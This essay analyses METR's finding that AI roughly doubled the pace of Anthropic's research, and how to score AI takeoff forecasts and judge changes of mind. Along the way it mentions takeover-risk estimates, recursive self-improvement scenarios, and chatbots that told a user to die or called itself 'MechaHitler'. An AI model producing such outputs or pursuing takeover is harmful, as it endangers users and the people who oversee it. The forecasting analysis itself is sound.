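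### Did AI cause it?

METR had thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because new ideas get harder to find and much progress comes from using more computing power. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to cause one. METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses for training did not start growing faster. The most obvious remaining explanation is AI's own work, but better human ideas and more staff are also possible. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

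METR's 80% is AI's share of the increase in the pace of progress. The research speedup instead compares progress with AI's help to progress without it. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen to 1.2, so the research speedup is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If AI is responsible for only half of the increase, the speedup is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3. If the 80% is right but the pace has risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, the speedup is about 1.2 or 2.1. These figures leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, because that help is part of the baseline.

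AI companies have often given people most of the credit for their progress. When Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the previous trend in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and "in a smaller part" to automation. AI did, however, contribute meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

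These statements don't contradict METR's 80%, which is about a different company from OpenAI and a later date than April. But they show that a steep curve alone isn't enough to identify its cause. Anthropic's own researchers would have disagreed with anyone who looked only at the jump in April and assumed that AI was improving itself.

The best way to find out how much AI helps would be an experiment in which some researchers use it and others don't. No company has done this with its whole research programme, so METR had to combine indirect evidence, including what staff told it about their own productivity.

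### What people say about their own speed

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be wrong. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had reduced the time they needed by about 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

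That was in early 2025, and the slowdown doesn't apply to current models. METR (2026) reported in February that newer tools probably do speed developers up. But Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that the trial had become difficult to repeat because many developers now refuse to work without AI. If the people who benefit most drop out, a trial of those who remain will underestimate the benefit. Developers who use AI also work differently from before, so it is hard to say how long they spent on any one task.

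Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity in 2026, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, which they gave in informal polls on Slack.

The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of 119 ÷ 80, or about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a figure of 12 only to 8. We have no reason to think the error is the same now, but a sceptic who cites the trial needs another argument to reduce the figure to 2.

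A better argument is that a company may not speed up as much as its staff do. Suppose AI makes half of a company's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other half. The work now takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or 54%, of the time it used to, so the company is only 1.8 times as fast. Staff could be entirely right that the half they were thinking of is 12 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up progress by about 70% relies on similar reasoning.

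People may also mean different things by "12 times as productive". Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for Mythos Preview. In the demanding sense that Greenblatt used for his milestones, this would mean AI is worth as much as making technical staff four times as fast at everything. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was that valuable, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Someone who finishes one task in a quarter of the time, because the new model happens to be good at it, might also report a fourfold gain, even though the benefit is much smaller.

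OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, which is a more demanding question. The median researcher would trade 40% of their team's headcount, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. If 60 people with these agents are worth 100 without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. Someone who believed in a twelvefold gain should be willing to give up more than 90% of the team. The answers are still self-reports, from a different company with different models, and researchers may not like to say that they would give up their colleagues. But the gap between 1.7 and 12 suggests that the wording of a question can matter a lot.

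Surveys also fail for more ordinary reasons. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because its sample was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions. The Mythos Preview survey had just 18 respondents, four of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it (METR, 2026). METR runs surveys itself and calls them "flawed but useful" (METR, 2026). People find complex questions about quantities hard to answer, but surveys are cheap and sometimes there is no other way to study something.

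Counting code avoids relying on impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies each researcher was more than twice as productive. A textbook model gives a similar answer. If research output depends on coding and other work, and coding has a weight of one third, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2.

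That result depends on each line being as useful as before. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises only 1.6-fold. The result also depends on whether extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other inputs. If every experiment needs fixed amounts of code and computing power, more code is useless once the computing power runs out. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

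There is decent evidence that AI has greatly sped up the work of individual researchers, but it isn't enough to tell a research speedup of 1.3 from one of 2. METR's 80% is an informed guess that METR itself calls very uncertain.

### What outsiders can check

METR based that guess partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. It sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the redacted material, which included most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

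The redactions make some of the three claims harder to check than others. An outsider can look at the published index scores, including those for unreleased models, and argue about whether the trend line bends, but can't run the tests on the unreleased models. The 80% figure is much harder to check, because it depends on how METR combined many pieces of evidence, and METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. An outsider who would have interpreted that material differently can't find out. Zvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might limit further acceleration.

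METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. That judgement still has some value because METR took no payment for the work, stated its doubts, and reported disagreements within its own team. Anthropic couldn't change METR's main conclusions, so the redactions can't have turned a finding of no acceleration into a finding that the pace had doubled. But they prevent critics from finding errors that METR missed.

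Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster and increase the risks that worry METR. He also says the details are commercially sensitive. The argument about risk is reasonable, but it is strongest for details of training methods. It is a weaker reason to hide how many people answered a survey or how METR weighed different kinds of evidence.

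An earlier report by Anthropic shows why it matters who gets to see the evidence. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

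The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true if the factor is 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a much lower number. According to KSL, METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

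Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees could publish assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design. Zvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Less drastically, a second evaluator could study the same private data and record its own estimate before seeing METR's. The public still couldn't examine the data, but it would learn whether two independent groups reached the same conclusion from it.

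### Will the loop sustain itself?

Even if AI has made research 1.7 times as fast, progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI leads to a large enough further improvement. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress within 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it is not confident about this. Its staff also heard at Anthropic that AI was mainly assisting researchers and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

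The most specific objection is Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. If "strength" means the share of each improvement that comes back as further improvement, a self-sustaining loop needs a strength of at least 1, and Naam's estimate puts the current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, an initial improvement of 1 leads to a further 0.2, then 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25. At 0.1, the total is 1.11. In a loop this weak, AI would eventually make progress 11–25% faster, but no faster than that.

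On the same simple assumptions, a research speedup of 1.7 corresponds to a strength of about 0.4, so the loop would have to be 2.5 times as strong to sustain itself. If METR's central estimates are right, Naam's range looks too pessimistic, but he could still be right that the loop is well short of what an explosion requires. The calculation assumes that the loop has reached a steady state and that its strength is constant. Neither is likely while AI is taking over more of the work each month.

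In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. METR's *Notes* supports him with the finding that about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in a popular programming benchmark would not have been good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's task-length chart implied.

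The figures that OpenAI published in November partly support his case.

| Time a person would need | Agents' success in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon, which is too often for a company to leave its research to them. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models efficiently. People have to do the tasks that agents can't, and those tasks will increasingly determine how fast the whole project moves.

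But the same figures show rapid improvement. Agents succeeded more often at tasks of four to eight hours in October than at tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. That is a fast exponential trend, though slower than the forecasts Naam criticises. Researchers may have given agents different kinds of task in October, however, which would make the comparison less reliable.

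Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published the kind of detail that OpenAI has. His evidence and METR's therefore come mostly from different companies. They also cover different stages of AI development. Naam looks at whether AI can do research tasks alone, while METR's index measures how quickly the resulting models improve. Agents that fail at half of their tasks could still double the pace of research if people can discard the failures with little effort.

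The past shape of the curve doesn't show whether AI is speeding up its own development either. In Epoch's test, two straight lines predicted best, which fits a single change of pace better than a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger. But several curves that bend continually upwards did nearly as well, and Epoch's data ended in April 2026. METR mentions signs that some growth rates at Anthropic have risen again recently.

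The coming year should provide a better test. If AI has given research a one-time boost, the index should keep rising at about twice its old pace through October 2027. If the loop is sustaining itself, the pace should climb to three or four times the old one without a matching increase in staff or computing power. A small rise would be inconclusive. The interval around METR's estimate for the past year already extends to 2.8 times the old pace, so a measurement of 2.3 times next year could easily differ from this year's only because of measurement error.

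### Which views of takeoff a twofold speedup favours

Both gradualists and many believers in fast takeoff expected something like METR's finding. Christiano argued that takeoff would be smooth because moderately good AI would help build its successors. In *AI 2027*, AI also speeds up research for some time before it takes over. Zvi says that Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario, which is stronger evidence about when takeoff will begin than about how long it will last.

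The finding is stronger evidence against two other views. One is that AI can't do much to help AI research. The other is that takeoff will come from a sudden discovery, with AI contributing little to research until shortly before then. Someone who holds the second view can reply that takeoff is near, but then has to accept a date by which it should have happened.

Suppose someone starts with a 25% probability for each of four views and estimates how likely a twofold speedup in 2026 was under each.

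| View | Probability of the speedup | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff through a loop that builds up visibly | 70% | 25% | 45% |
| Gradual takeoff | 60% | 25% | 39% |
| Fast takeoff from a sudden discovery | 20% | 25% | 13% |
| AI never helps research much | 5% | 25% | 3% |

With these invented figures, belief in some kind of fast takeoff rises from 50% to 58%. But belief in a gradual takeoff rises proportionally more, so the odds of fast over gradual fall from 2:1 to 1.5:1. For someone who had never taken the sudden discovery seriously, those odds would rise slightly instead. People can therefore agree completely about METR's evidence and still disagree about whether it favors a fast takeoff over a gradual one.

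The finding is also consistent with Narayanan's view, although it fits awkwardly with his six steps. His list puts faster progress after the automation of a whole process, but Anthropic seems to have sped up while people still direct the research. He can fairly say that this is not yet recursive self-improvement. His claim that people will remain a bottleneck is also compatible with a doubling, because a bottleneck limits how fast research can go but doesn't necessarily keep it at its old pace.

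A second doubling would be more informative. Suppose the pace has a 50% chance of reaching four times its old level by the end of 2027 if there is a loop that leads to a fast takeoff, and a 15% chance if takeoff is gradual. Seeing that pace would then favour the fast view by more than three to one. Not seeing it would favour the gradual view by 85 to 50, or 1.7 to one.

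## How to score a forecast and judge a change of mind

By January 2028, many forecasts about AI research will have come true or failed, and people will want to know whose judgement to trust next. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. Forecasters mostly use two:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

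Logarithmic score = −log₂(probability given to what actually happened)

A lower score is better under both. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, and another gives a 5% chance.

| Forecast | Brier, if it doesn't arrive | Brier, if it does | Logarithmic, if it doesn't arrive | Logarithmic, if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
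| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.07 bits | 4.32 bits |

The gap between two forecasters' logarithmic scores, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the AI doesn't arrive, the second forecaster is ahead by 0.93 bits, a ratio of 1.9 to 1 (95 ÷ 50). If it does arrive, the first is ahead by 3.32 bits, or 10 to 1.

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is p and states q should expect a Brier penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Their choice of q affects only the second term, which is zero only if q equals p. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

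The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on very small probabilities. If a disaster happens after one sceptic gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 13.3 bits, and that gap reflects the 100-fold difference between their probabilities. Someone who gave it 0% gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore better for judging people who dismiss a catastrophe.

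Forecasters often give a range of dates instead of a single probability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives ranges for the arrival of the Automated Coder, or fully automated coding. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Kokotajlo therefore gave a 10% chance that there would still be no Automated Coder in April 2030, and Lifland gave slightly less than 50%. If that happens, the result will favour Lifland's forecast by almost five to one.

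### Would an uneventful 2027 discredit anyone?

In November 2026 Zvi warned that if 2027 passes without a radical change, some people will call everyone who thought such a change was possible "discredited", and will use this to dismiss predictions of recursive self-improvement for good. He thinks those forecasters should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the statistician Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 US presidential election. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure Clinton would win.

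Silver's final forecast gave Trump about a 29% chance. A Clinton win would have favoured the people who gave her 99% over Silver by 99 to 71, or 1.4 to 1, whereas Trump's win favoured Silver by 29 to 1. The same calculation works for 2027 if a doubter gives a superhuman AI researcher a 5% chance.

| Probability the believer gave | If it doesn't arrive, odds in the doubter's favour | If it does, odds in the believer's favour |
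|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.4 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 70% | 3.2 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 90% | 9.5 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

Zvi is right about anyone who gave the event a 50% chance or less. Someone who had trusted the doubter and the 50% forecaster equally should still put about a third of their trust in the 50% forecaster after a year without the event. Even a sceptic who had called the event impossible would gain only 2 to 1 on that forecaster, because nobody can give the right outcome more than 100%. But Zvi's warning does not apply to a believer who said 90%. Zvi himself thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely.

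The protection also weakens with each repeated forecast that fails. If every January a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening that year and a doubter gives it 5%, five years without the event favour the doubter by 1.9^5, or about 25 to 1.

Zvi adds that most events happen later than the earliest date a forecaster ever gives as their median, the date by which they think the event is 50% likely. Medians shift with the news, so the earliest one comes from when the forecaster was most impressed by AI. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026. A critic who remembers only the 2027 median is judging him by the earliest of these dates.

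### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* tells a single story and doesn't give each event a probability, so neither scoring rule applies to it. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead estimated how fast events were moving compared with the story. For each numerical prediction about 2025, they calculated a pace, which is 1 if events were on schedule and 0.5 if they were moving half as fast. They then used the average pace to adjust their guess about the rest of the story.

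| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall pace depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to combine the predictions within each category and then average the categories, which gave 58–66%. They argued that computing power matters less than what AI can do with it. They chose the less flattering figure, so they probably weren't trying to make themselves look good. They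 could have avoided any doubt about this by fixing the weights when they published the scenario.

The pace was especially low for AI's help to researchers, mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. Suppose forecasters think in April that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast and will make it 1.4 times as fast by December. In December they estimate 1.25, but they also decide that the true figure in April was only 1.05. The speedup then rose by a quarter of the predicted amount if measured from the original starting point, and by the full amount if measured from the corrected one. The first answer is better for judging whether the scenario was accurate, and the second for judging how fast the world is changing. Nobody can observe this speedup directly, so the team was comparing one of its own guesses with another.

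Authors who grade their own forecasts face many choices like this. The team's published graph of the length of coding task that AI can complete contained an error, so it didn't match the model behind it. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on the graph but 104% of the pace in the model. The team reported both figures, but readers in 2025 had seen only the graph. The team also wrote in the scenario that incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, when one chatbot told a user to die, would no longer happen by late 2025. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team called this only a potential counterexample, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users provoked, and users had partly provoked this.

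When the team regraded the scenario in August 2026, it put the pace at 70–90%. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the team had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which contained one of the scenario's worst misses, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly gone well. Some of the change may therefore come from grading a different set of predictions. The team acknowledged that China had apparently not merged its AI projects in mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted. Its biggest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, which had hardly risen in the survey it had chosen. The team wondered whether it should have picked another measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, but it still counted the miss. It was right to do so, because a better measure should be used only for future predictions.

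The authors published a spreadsheet of the numerical predictions, so anyone who dislikes their weights can try others. It is harder to fix the fact that the grades cover only the start of the scenario. The scenario places takeoff in 2027, and the predictions for 2025 were about coding agents, revenue and data centres, which gradualists also expected to grow. A perfect score would have shown that the authors understood the AI industry well, but it would hardly have tested their claim that AI can go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year.

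### Other graders and other scenarios

An outsider who picks different measures may reach a different verdict. Naam calls many of these forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate", but thinks the scenario greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research. The team's 104% and his verdict can both be right, since AI can improve as fast as predicted on tidy coding problems but more slowly on messy ones. Naam's measure is more relevant to the scenario, because the AI in it has to do actual research.

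Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Two years later, one reader graded eight of its predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade, but Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the best. The grader judged each claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, even if a more defensible reading was available afterwards. He also stated what would reverse his verdicts. For example, he would reopen the question of open models if they fell more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row. He acknowledged as a weakness that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade but may not be the most important.

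Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on a scenario he wrote in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten judged it in 2025 to be almost entirely right so far, with three exceptions: the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, earlier than the mid-2024 date he predicted; AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, earlier than his date of 2025; and a rise in AI propaganda never came. Scott Alexander wrote this assessment while volunteering on *AI 2027*, so it wasn't independent. The scenario is still impressive for something written before ChatGPT. But people went back to it because it had come true, and a fair test of Kokotajlo's skill would compare it with the other scenarios that people wrote that year.

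### From 2028 to 2030 and back

The team changed its dates repeatedly after publishing *AI 2027*. The table gives the two authors' medians for AI that can match the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in their model, and evidence that AI slowed developers down |
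| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

Several newspapers made the shift towards later dates look larger than it was by comparing the authors' old mode (2027, the single year they thought most likely) with their new median. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 65% likely that the event will come later. Moving the median from 2028 to 2030 was a real change of mind, but nobody on the team had been confident of 2027.

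The later dates came partly from the model that the team published in December 2025. AI Futures Project reported that this model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. By spring the dates were already moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had kept up a fast trend in coding, and that one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the ability full automation would require. After METR's report on Anthropic in November, the whole team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

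### Updating or moving the goalposts?

People should change their minds when they get new evidence, so a forecaster who says 2028, then 2030, then 2027 isn't necessarily fitting the story to whatever happened last. Updating means changing the probability of a claim, while moving the goalposts means changing the claim, or what counts against it, after seeing how things turned out. To tell them apart, a critic can check whether the forecaster said beforehand what kind of evidence would change the forecast, and whether the probabilities then moved as far as the forecaster's stated model implied.

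The team passes the first check because early in 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what they would watch that year, and studies of how much AI speeds up AI research came first. METR's report was such a study. When the team returned to 2027, it also reversed the assumption that had produced the later dates, because METR had found a bigger speedup before full automation than the December model allowed.

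For the second check, Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's guesses that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They then ran their model and kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure in November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A forecast of "likely in 2027" fits these results well.

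But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the same model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%. Suppose someone believed the 4%, and thought METR would report a figure this high 70% of the time if the speedup was that large and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After reading the report, they should think a speedup that large only 23% likely. So either the 4% was far too low, or the team now puts too much trust in METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues favour the first explanation and looked for the fault in their model, but reached no firm conclusion. Much of their change of mind therefore comes from distrust of the model, and the model can't be used to work out how much should.

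The team has also changed what it forecasts. Until August 2026, its members hadn't agreed whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Since then, the dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they rule out less. The team announced this before the outcome was known, so it wasn't redefining the forecast to excuse a miss. Still, dates from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable, and neither are dates for the different milestones the team has used. The team could make its record easier to follow by continuing to publish a forecast for each old question until it is answered.

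Greenblatt has updated his timelines in both directions. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, and when it didn't happen, he lowered his chance of full automation before 2028 (Redwood Research, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Then two new models beat his expectations. He didn't think this meant much by itself, because some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. When their successors beat his expectations again, he moved his forecast earlier (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*).

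### Forecasts that were too low

Greenblatt still expected too little. According to Zvi, he forecast that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If that was an 80% range, a true speedup of 1.7 falls in the other 20%. Under the logarithmic score, Kokotajlo's 4% would give him a penalty of 4.6 bits, while someone who said 20% would get 2.3 bits. The result would therefore favour that person by five to one. These scores are provisional because METR's figure is a guess.

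One such miss proves little, since about one in 25 events given a 4% chance should happen. The two forecasts were also about the same development, so they are closer to one mistake than two. But critics usually accuse these forecasters of expecting too much from AI, and this time they expected too little. In 2025 Kokotajlo's team had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. The team corrected that but then underestimated how quickly the help would grow.

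Zvi thinks they should have seen it coming. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times alongside its model Opus 5.5, and staff at AI companies had been describing rapid acceleration for months. His criticism is fair for anyone who believed the companies. Someone who thought the companies were exaggerating had a good reason to wait for an outside evaluator, but should have said beforehand that they were waiting for one.

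Anthropic had set a threshold in advance in its safety policy. From July 2026, progress counted as dramatically accelerated under the policy if it was twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI was plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that the company had already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently" do so. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report or see the unredacted version. Writing the threshold down kept the company from choosing a new one in November, but the policy didn't specify which months to measure from. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR suspects it may have been, then doubling that pace may not amount to doubling the fastest sustained rate.

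### Christiano's forecasts for 2027

Christiano, the best-known gradualist, also changed his mind in November 2026. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said the risk over three years was high, and that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make takeover something like a coin flip.

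These forecasts differ in how much anyone will learn from them. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027 and developers haven't slowed down, Christiano's one third will lose to a doubter's 5% by 1.4 to 1, almost exactly the ratio by which Silver would have lost to people who were sure of Clinton if she had won. If there has been no takeover by then either, the takeover forecast will lose to a forecast of 1% by only 1.1 to 1. The coin-flip forecast will probably never be scored, because Christiano doesn't expect developers to take the fastest possible route.

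Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that his most obvious error has been that AI moved "way faster than I anticipated". He credits his recent change of mind to AI's results in mathematics and computer science research and to the reports from METR and Anthropic. Both are relevant to the pace of AI research, and he explains why. But he also says that he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events behind his estimate of takeover risk, and that any such number expresses someone's subjective opinion. Without a model, nobody can check whether he changed his estimate by the right amount. He could make his next change of mind easier to judge by saying now how far his estimate of one third would fall if, say, Anthropic's pace in mid-2027 were still only double the old one.

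His change of mind and the *AI 2027* team's are not two independent confirmations, either. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world, and many of them were reacting to the same report. If METR's estimate is wrong, the same error will have misled them all.

Sceptics can be judged in the same way. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who justified forecasts of AI before 2030 by extending straight lines on graphs. The post now opens with the note "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" The original argument remains below the note, so readers can see what the author expected and decide which part failed.

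## How to recognise a view that no observation could count against

The sceptic who wrote "It looks like I was wrong!" above an old post could do so because the post had ruled something out. Some people, perhaps without intending to, hold views about takeoff in a way that will never require them to admit a mistake. They may word their views vaguely, predict nothing except the final outcome, or habitually explain each surprise after it happens.

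### Warning signs

One sign of such a view is that its key term could fit any outcome. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, complain that people in boardrooms and schools repeat "AI is going to change everything" while imagining futures on entirely different scales. Someone who expected better office software and someone who expected the end of paid work could both later claim to have been right. "Superintelligence" and "discontinuity" have the same problem if a speaker defines them only after seeing the results.

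Another sign is that someone makes predictions only about the endpoint, so nothing that happens before then can show them wrong. In an early essay quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He now deliberately avoids giving dates for superhuman AI, according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, though he may have learned a sensible lesson from his mistakes.

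People can also count every result as support. Ben Landau-Taylor gives an example in Palladium. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their populations in about a decade. Baldwin's forecast was definite and wrong, yet many who had predicted the end of civilisation felt vindicated because the war had been terrible.

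The last sign is a date that moves without explanation. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Elon Musk as saying in 2025 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure". That forecast is definite and will be wrong if 2026 ends without superintelligence. If Musk then changes the date to 2027, people should ask him why.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) found evidence that forecasters tend to place AI 15 to 25 years in the future, no matter when they are writing. This pattern doesn't show that any one forecaster kept postponing the date, since different people made the forecasts. But someone who said "in 20 years" in 2000 and again in 2020 has moved the date from 2020 to 2040 and should explain why.

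Landau-Taylor is also suspicious of caveats. He writes that careful thinkers speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody can publicly prove them wrong. One of his examples is a clarification that *AI 2027* later added about its dates, but a footnote in the original had already explained them. His general point is fair for anyone who says only that something "could" happen. Adding a probability fixes this without removing the caveat.

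### The charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a book with that title. They argue that if developers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, it will have preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. That November, three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) that the book's case is untestable. They make three claims that are worth judging separately: that the theory predicts nothing about present AI, that Yudkowsky and Soares explain evidence only after the fact, and that their reasoning resembles theology.

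Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also has consequences for the systems people use today; they don't ask for an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They complain that the chapter on why AI will have the wrong goals has about 800 words of dialogue between fictional aliens, over 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and almost no empirical research.

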